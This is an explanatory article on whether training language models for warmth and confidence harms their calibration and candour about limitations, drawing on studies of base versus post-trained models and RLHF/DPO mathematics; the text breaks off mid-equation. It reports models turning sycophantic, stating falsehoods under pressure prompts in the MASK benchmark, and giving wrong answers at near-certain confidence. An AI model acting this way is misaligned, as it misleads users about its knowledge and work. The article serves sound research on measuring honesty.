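# Does training AI models to be warm and confident make them less honest about their limitations?

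## What does it mean for a model to be honest about its limitations?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what text comes next. Companies turn these models into assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, through further training that shapes both what the assistants can do and how they sound. Much of that training relies on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people tend to prefer answers that sound friendly and confident. Researchers have therefore asked whether the same training makes assistants worse at judging when they may be wrong, or less likely to say so.

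OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user uploads a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. One reply that OpenAI marks as a violation begins "It looks like ibuprofen, which is a common pain reliever". A friendlier assistant might make the same mistake by saying: "Happy to help! That's ibuprofen, so it should take care of the ache nicely." The user can't tell from this reply that the label was unreadable. A candid reply can be just as kind: "Happy to help! The photo is too blurry for me to read the label, and I don't want to guess with medicine. Could you type out the name for me?"

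Developers write rules on the assumption that a model can be both warm and candid. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks Claude to avoid even white lies. It gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude need not dwell on the missed chance, and can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time and that the grief reflects how much the person cared. Anthropic describes the ideal as being "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces this combination.

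### How an assistant is made

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Post-training covers all the later stages, which turn it into a model that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated events and facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

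In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts the next piece of text, but now in example conversations. It learns the form and tone of the answers, so it can become warmer without anyone rating its replies. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten in a warmer style and found that the models made more errors afterward.

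Preference training usually follows. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a single score, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often. Lambert explains that SFT pushes a model word by word towards a given text, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Lambert credits RLHF with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers we now expect".

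A confident tone can most easily earn a reward at this stage. Raters may prefer an answer because it is right, because it is kind or because it sounds certain. Their preferences don't come with reasons, so a reward model can learn to score all three qualities highly. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, for example. A friendly tone earns nothing there, but a confident guess still can if the checker gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

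Character training uses the same tools for a narrower purpose, which is to give an assistant stable traits, values and manner. Companies disclose little about how they do it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open version, with eleven personas and three small models. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model answered prompts while playing the persona, and the model in training answered the same prompts without the persona. The researchers used DPO to train the model to favour the in-character replies, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself that it had generated.

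Maiya and colleagues report that the method changes manner more than content. The original model and its sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all refused to say where to buy steroids, each in its own voice. But the written traits can bear directly on candour. The humorous persona includes a line about acknowledging its own imperfections, while the "remorseful" one plays down its skills and so overstates its limitations. Lambert writes that as of 2026 the core trade-offs of character training remain unknown.

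### Four properties that can fail separately

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions, states 60% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. It has made 40 mistakes, but a user who saw its confidence estimates would have expected about that many.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right but says it is certain every time. It is more accurate than the model with 40 mistakes, but its calibration is worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this matters in practice because a user has no way to tell the ten wrong answers from the ninety right ones.

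Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues test for it by adding a false belief to a question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A model that would otherwise answer Paris but answers London is both sycophantic and inaccurate. An example in OpenAI's rules shows sycophancy by itself more clearly. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and the assistant praises the vivid details without mentioning the syllables. Each compliment may be defensible, but the user doesn't get the criticism they asked for.

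Belief honesty means that a model's statements under pressure match its answers to neutral questions. For example, a model might consistently answer, when asked plainly, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is correct, but write that it was below 5% when instructed to produce a cheerful press statement. The press statement fails the test of belief honesty because it contradicts the model's neutral answer. The error isn't due to a lack of knowledge or to echoing a user's opinion, since no user offered one.

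*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a checkable statement, such as the one about poverty, with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers also ask a neutral question about the same fact three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no statements. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. This working definition leaves open whether language models believe things in the human sense. A second language model classifies the position each reply takes. Comparing the pressured statement with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy. A reply does not count as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no consistent belief.

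Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A benchmark of factual questions would have ranked the larger models as more truthful.

MASK measures candour about limitations less directly. It counts only outright false statements, so an assistant that leaves out a well-founded doubt passes, even though OpenAI considers it a lie by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Most of the statements in MASK also concern the outside world rather than the model itself. A group of examples in which the model must confirm or take back a falsehood it has already told comes closest to testing candour about its own failings.

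### What a candid model would report

OpenAI asks its assistant to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". These cover at least three kinds of limitation, and each needs a different check.

Researchers have most often measured whether a model expresses doubt about a single answer. For example, a model may get 337 on a competition math problem by making an assumption it can't justify. An honest reply gives the number and states the assumption. Researchers can check many such replies at once by comparing the confidence in each answer with whether it was right.

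Honesty about limitations also involves the broader question of what a model can do. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a fixed calculation produces from any piece of text. A model may have memorized the hash of "hello", because programming tutorials repeat it, but be unable to produce the hash of "gremlin" without a tool. In that case, OpenAI wants the assistant to say it is not sure and recommend the tool. Checking a model's claim about what it can do requires testing that ability.

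A model may also have to report faults in its own work. In OpenAI's example, every line of a poem must have exactly 9 or 13 syllables, and the assistant should hand over its draft and add that the user may want to check the count. Such reports matter more when the work is a long piece of software that the user will never read line by line. Testing this kind of honesty means comparing the report with the work, and a model that is well calibrated on quiz questions may still fail.

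This does not mean that a model should hedge, or express doubt, in every reply. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that hedges on everything gives the user no useful signal.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose that every answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

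$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of groups and *n<sub>m</sub>* the number of answers in group *m*. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* in an answer and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

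$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first hundred and zero for the second. Each group is half of the total, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The table keeps those 200 answers as they are and changes only the confidence attached to them.

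| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (as above) | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| 70% and 60% (matches accuracy) | 0 | 0.225 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 |

The last row shows a weakness in ECE. A model can get a perfect score by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which does not help the user decide which answers to check. The Brier score penalises this, though only slightly in the example. However, it also rises when a model gets more questions wrong, so a worse Brier score does not by itself show worse calibration.

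### Two readings of confidence

The confidence figure can come from two places. Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let *q<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that the model gives to the *k*-th token of an answer, in light of the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer of *K* tokens is then the product:

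$$P(\text{answer})=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_K$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.71 here. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly confident".

A model's token confidence can disagree with the percentage it states. Token confidence measures how likely a particular wording is, so it may be low even when the model is confident in a fact, because the probability is split among several ways of phrasing it. A stated percentage is generated text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes results suggesting that these percentages imitate how people write about confidence in the training text instead of reflecting the model's uncertainty.

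*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence on the same questions. How well calibrated the two measures are relative to each other can also depend on language. On one multiple-choice test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence in African languages, but almost no difference between the two in English.

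Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring token probabilities. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which of the two signals looked better calibrated. Researchers who claim that training damaged calibration therefore need to specify which signal and prompt they used.

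Users see only the text, so they have to rely on the model's stated confidence and hedges. Kim and Kang's results count against treating token confidence as the model's private opinion and any higher stated figure as a kind of lie, since a private opinion should not move from 0.149 to 0.732 when the prompt changes. A fairer test, borrowing the design of MASK, would ask for the model's confidence in a neutral setting, then check whether it reports a different figure for the same answer when it speaks in a warm or self-assured persona.

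### Three claims to test

The question of whether warm and confident training makes models less honest about their limitations combines three claims.

1. Training for warmth raises the number of errors. The test is to put the same questions to a model before and after the training and count the wrong answers.
2. Rewarding assurance harms calibration. The test is to compare confidence with accuracy before and after the reward, using the same signal both times.
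3. Warmth training or rewarded assurance makes a model's reports about itself less truthful. The test is to compare those reports with what the model says when asked neutrally, with what it can do, or with the work it has done.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found higher expected calibration error (ECE) after post-training in all six open models it examined. But post-training combines many changes, so the result does not show that rewarding models for sounding assured caused the increase.

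The claims are also easy to confuse in the data. A model that answers at 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Its ECE rises to 0.10 if warmth training cuts its accuracy to 70% without changing its confidence, or if preference training raises its confidence to 90% without changing its accuracy. The ECE alone doesn't distinguish these two models or show whether either would have stated a lower confidence in a neutral setting.

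## Are models less well calibrated after post-training?

In most comparisons of open models, the post-trained version is less well calibrated than the base model. The base model's probabilities tend to match its accuracy, while the post-trained version's tend to be too high. Researchers agree less on how large the change is, which stage of training causes it, and whether asking a model to state its confidence avoids the problem.

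### The first measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave each answer's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

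The team also ran a quick experiment on a version that had gone through RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, so they adjusted its temperature, a setting that spreads out or sharpens a model's probabilities. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of option *i* and *T* is the temperature, the adjusted probability is:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the model's calibration on three different tests. If a model gives four options probabilities of 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%, that temperature lowers the first to about 64% and raises the others. The options stay in the same order, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. RLHF seems to have pushed this model's probabilities towards the extremes by a similar factor everywhere, which is easy to correct.

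Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result consistent with that warning, although for a different training method. A model trained with DPO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.195, and adjusting the temperature reduced it only to 0.113.

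OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. Few developers have published similar comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent reports on major models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, often in both base and post-trained versions.

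Another early study found a way around the problem by asking models how sure they were. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants: ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. Many assistants did not provide token probabilities, so the team asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer instead. They compared this sampled confidence with the percentage the model stated alongside its answer.

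The stated percentages were usually better calibrated. On trivia questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.078 for sampled confidence and 0.024 for stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 0.445 and 0.350, so GPT-4 was still far too confident. Asking it for four possible answers, with a probability for each, reduced the error on TruthfulQA to 0.198. But the first version of Claude had a higher error on science questions for stated confidence (0.265) than for sampled confidence (0.216), and the gains for Llama 2 were less consistent.

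Tian and colleagues compared a post-trained model's token confidence with the confidence it stated. They also found that RLHF generally made the token confidence of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated. But they did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so their results don't show whether post-training made stated confidence better or worse calibrated.

### Six models before and after

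In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

Post-training usually introduces a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. To distinguish the effect of the format from that of the training, the team ran each post-trained model twice, first with the same plain prompt as the base model and then in its chat format. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest overall increases in ECE, and the average of all six.

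| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained, chat format | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, plain prompt | ECE: post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Average of six | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated, so a rise in mistakes cannot explain the higher calibration error. Their confidence must have risen more than their accuracy did.

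On average, the training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027, but the balance varies widely between model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two contributed almost equally (0.051 and 0.049), and in the 70B version the format contributed slightly more than the training. In Qwen3 4B, the training added 0.197 and the format only 0.002. Model size does not explain all of this variation, since Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B are the same size but the total increase was 0.20 for Qwen and 0.36 for Gemma. Developers use different data and methods, and the size of the increase seems to depend on those choices.

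Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models to state their confidence, either as a percentage or by choosing a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Post-training made both kinds of rating less well calibrated in all six models. For percentages, the average ECE rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the post-trained models in chat format. For phrases, it rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

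These errors are so large partly because the team had each model rate all four options in turn, and only one was right. A model that said "85%" every time would have an ECE of 0.60. Tian and colleagues mostly scored the answer that the model preferred, so the two studies' figures are not comparable. On open questions, a post-trained assistant's stated confidence may still be better calibrated than its token confidence. But the newer results rule out the possibility that post-training damages only the hidden probabilities and leaves the confidence that the model states intact.

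The base models' ECE of 0.39 is poor. Base models are well calibrated in their token probabilities, but these models were already bad at stating their confidence in words before post-training.

### Wrong answers at 95% confidence

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often models were both wrong and nearly certain, using five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An average error doesn't show how common these mistakes are, and they matter most when a system uses confidence to decide which answers a person should check.

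The team asked 22,267 factual questions with short answers, such as who wrote a particular novel. Many were about obscure people and places. The team measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the team's counts, show what share of all answers at or above 95% confidence were wrong.

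| Model | Confident errors: base | Confident errors: post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong: base | Share of confident answers that were wrong: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

After post-training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers at 95% confidence or more. This is partly because they gave two to four times as many answers at that confidence level, including many more right ones. That increase alone would be harmless, but the share of those answers that were wrong also rose. A calibrated model can be wrong in up to 5% of them. All five base models stayed within that limit, and the post-trained models exceeded it by a factor of two to five.

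Repeated sampling, a common way to detect guesses, was little better than chance at telling these confident errors from confident right answers. The method assumes that a model will give varied answers when it doesn't know the fact. But when the researchers drew ten more answers to the questions behind these errors, with some randomness in the wording, 68% of the errors came back as the same false name.

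Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of error inside Mistral 7B. They took 4,000 confident answers, half of them right, and trained a simple classifier to tell right from wrong using the model's internal activations. After ten rounds of DPO, activations from the middle layers onwards let the classifier rank a random right answer above a random wrong one 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well on the base model. Post-training had therefore not erased the internal difference between right and wrong answers, even though the model gave both nearly full confidence. The classifier learned from answers labelled right or wrong, and the model has no such labels when it answers, so this result doesn't mean that the model was hiding doubt.

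### How far the counts hold up

The study has weaknesses that affect the size of its headline result. One is that accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in all five pairs, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it rose. The fall may be due to the scoring, in which a program extracted a short answer from each reply and checked it against a list of accepted names. Base models saw two worked examples and tended to reply with just a name. An assistant may add a preamble or put the name on a later line, where the program could miss it.

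The researchers had two people check 500 of the confident errors, and 493 were real mistakes. This is good evidence that the confident errors are genuine, but it doesn't settle whether the measured accuracy is right, because most wrong answers fell below 95% confidence and weren't checked. Even so, scoring problems could explain only part of the worse calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by about 10 points and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262. If scoring problems caused the whole fall in accuracy, correcting them would lower the ECE by at most 0.10.

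The study's tables are also inconsistent with each other. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main results but rises for every model in a breakdown by question set. The main table lists 55.3% accuracy for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the breakdown lists 32.1% on one question set and 48.6% on the other, and no average of the two can reach 55.3%. The same base model has 38, 63 or 23 confident errors, depending on the table. For Qwen3 8B, confident errors increase 35-fold in the main results but only 10-fold in another comparison.

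The base models made so few confident errors that a few dozen answers either way can double or halve these ratios, so "ten to 35 times" is only a rough estimate. The increase itself is much more certain, since confident errors rise sharply in all of these tables.

Huang and colleagues also tested three post-trained models without the chat format and still found many more confident errors than in the base models: 13.7 times as many in Mistral 7B, 6.0 times in Llama 3 8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3 8B. They conclude that changes to the models themselves account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts don't support this for Qwen3 8B or Llama 3 8B, where removing the format eliminated 59% and 83% of the confident errors, compared with 47% in Mistral 7B.

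The prompt for the post-trained models also lacked the base models' instruction to answer concisely and their two worked examples, although the team describes the prompts as identical. These omissions could explain some of the remaining difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the base and post-trained models the same plain prompt, so their test is better evidence that post-training harms calibration even without the chat format. The format may matter more when a model has to write out a name than when it picks a letter.

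### Which stage does the damage?

A few developers have released the versions between the base model and the finished assistant, so researchers can compare the stages. One example is the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Huang and colleagues put their questions to the base model and to the version produced by each of the three stages.

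| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. It fell with SFT, then fell further with DPO and the verifiable rewards. Changes in answer length can't explain this, because answers stayed at about three tokens at every stage.

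A second series, built on Mistral 7B, is harder to interpret. At the 95% threshold, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is probably misleading, because the SFT version answered in sentences of about ten tokens or more. Ordinary words such as "The" and "official" have many plausible alternatives, so their lower probabilities pull the answer's average below 95%. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 80%, the SFT version made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). The DPO version gave even longer answers, which should also have reduced its count, yet it made by far the most confident errors at 95%.

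In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70%.

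The team ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. The overall result is the same as for token confidence, although the measure is very different.

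Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The researchers had expected this because SFT keeps the base model's objective of predicting text and DPO does not.

Both teams found that DPO makes models overconfident, but they differ on SFT. Lower entropy after SFT doesn't by itself show harm, because a model that is right more often should also be more confident. The rise from 4% to 8% in the Tülu series is better evidence of harm because it passes the 5% limit. But each series is only one case, and the Tülu and Mistral versions were trained on different example conversations. Some SFT data may encourage overconfidence while other data does not.

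Post-training doesn't always make models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer, so the measured confidence was too low. On harder, competition-style problems, the same kind of model was overconfident. Results from short factual questions may not apply to assistants that reason at length before they reply.

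Across these studies, post-training as a whole tends to make open models overconfident on factual questions. None of the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in warmth, so we can't tell from these results how much warmth contributes. In the last stage of Tülu 3's training, a program checks the model's answers and gives no credit for friendliness. Confident errors still rose from 621 to 852 during that stage, which suggests that warmth is not the only cause.

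## Why would rewarding good answers make a model too sure?

Reward training can make a model overconfident even if nobody rewards it for sounding sure. Suppose the two most likely answers to a question have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. A model trained to predict text does best by assigning them those probabilities, but one trained to maximize reward does best by giving the first answer almost every time. The probability it assigns to that answer then rises well above 60%, although the answer is no more likely to be right.

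### Why predicting text favours calibration

In pretraining, which produces the base model, the model gives a probability to every possible next token and then sees which one the text contains. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, and training adjusts the model to lower this loss. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first is the one in the text a fraction *a* of the time. If the model gives the first answer a probability of *q*, its average loss is:

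$$L(q)=-a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when *q* equals *a*. If *a* is 0.6, the loss is 0.673 at a confidence of 60%, 0.696 at 70% and 1.06 at 92%. Overconfidence raises the loss because a confident prediction incurs such a high loss when it is wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended this reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its loss would fall if it gave slightly less probability to every wording of its top answer whenever its confidence was 70%. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

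Nakkiran and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that pretraining finds any of these adjustments that are easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work partly supports this assumption. Some adjustments may be hard to learn because the model writes one token at a time. To make all the "Paris" answers less likely, it needs to know before writing the first word how likely its answer is to be Paris. They proved that a model with this information would need only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment, but not that training would find that circuit.

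To test this idea, the researchers took five base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained a small add-on for each to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, which final answers the model would give and how often. They did this for one-word answers, full sentences and step-by-step reasoning. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the base model was well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor for step-by-step reasoning, where a model usually can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation across only 15 combinations of model and answer style.

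The theory covers only training that minimises cross-entropy loss, so it neither predicts nor rules out calibration after RLHF or DPO. It also applies only to how often a model gives each answer, not to the confidence the model states in words.

A calibrated model can still be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that models that predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. A base model that has never seen a person's birthday may spread its probability over hundreds of dates, but it still has to write one of them to complete the sentence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

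An assistant that said "I don't know" to those questions would be more useful, but its probabilities would no longer match the training text. Some departure from the base model's behaviour is therefore desirable, but it is a problem if the assistant still names a date and gives it a much higher probability than before.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

RLHF usually balances two aims: earning a high reward and staying close to the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

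$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *π<sub>0</sub>* is the starting model, *π* is the model in training and *r(y)* is the reward for answer *y*. The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *π*'s probabilities have moved from *π<sub>0</sub>*'s, and *β* sets how strongly the formula penalizes that change.

At the best balance, the quantity *r(y)* − *β* ln(*π(y)*/*π<sub>0</sub>(y)*) is the same for every answer, because otherwise the model could gain by moving probability from one answer to another. Rearranging this condition gives the formula that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives for the ideal model:

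$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*). Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher, and *β* is 0.5. The first answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.39, so its new probability is:

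$$\frac{0.6\times7.39}{0.6\times7.39+0.4}\approx0.92$$

If that answer is still right 60% of the time, the model is now overconfident by 32 percentage points. The effect depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to *β*, so a small difference has the same effect as a large one if the penalty for drifting is proportionally smaller.

| Reward difference divided by *β* | New probability of the first answer | Overconfidence if it is right 60% of the time |
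|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 points |
| 1 | 0.80 | 20 points |
| 2 | 0.92 | 32 points |
| 4 | 0.99 | 39 points |

*SuperHF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to RLHF, notes that maximising reward without the penalty leads a model to put all its probability on a single best response.

The 2022 derivation treats this as Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes a starting belief. The starting model supplies the belief, and the reward acts as the evidence. A reward that reliably identified true answers would make the model more accurate as well as more confident. But a rater may prefer an answer for its style, and the formula raises that answer's probability as much as if the rater had preferred it for being true.

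The formula also suggests that rewarding warmth need not make a model surer of its facts. If the model can phrase either answer warmly, and the reward model adds the same bonus for warmth to both, the bonus cancels out and the probabilities of the two answers stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The probabilities change when the bonus is larger for one answer, for example because the user would rather hear it. Rewarding warmth could also make the model less candid about its uncertainty if raters find "It's Paris" friendlier than "I think it's Paris", since training would then make the version without the hedge more likely.

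### Rewarding only correct answers

A reward for correctness can have the same effect. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no credit for tone. On many questions, the model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%, and the model can't tell when each is right. The favourite earns 0.6 points on average and the second choice 0.4. The difference is only 0.2, but if *β* is 0.05, that is 4 times *β*, and the probability that the model gives its favourite answer rises from 0.60 to about 0.99.

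This change makes the model more accurate. If there are two possible answers and the model's favourite is right 60% of the time, then giving the favourite 60% of the time and the other 40% makes it right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the questions. If it nearly always gives its favourite, it is right on almost 60%. Likewise, a person betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should bet on heads every time, without believing that heads is certain.

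After reward training, a token probability of 0.99 may mean only that the answer is the model's best option, so overconfident token probabilities don't prove that anyone taught the model to sound sure. This could help explain the Tülu 3 results from Huang and colleagues, in which confident errors kept rising during the stage that rewards only answers a program can verify. The formula can't confirm this, because it describes the ideal result on the training questions, and a real model may behave differently on other questions.

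Rewards for correctness may also explain why Kadavath and colleagues could largely fix an early RLHF model's calibration with a single temperature of 2.5. For example, a calibrated model might give its top answers to three two-option questions probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Training with a reward for correctness and a *β* of 0.3 raises these to about 0.75, 0.97 and 0.997. A temperature of 2.5 then lowers them to 0.61, 0.79 and 0.92, close to the original values. The comparison is loose because the RLHF model's rewards came from human preferences, which only partly track correctness.

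### How DPO can keep widening the gap

DPO aims for the same ideal model. For each pair of a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, it minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

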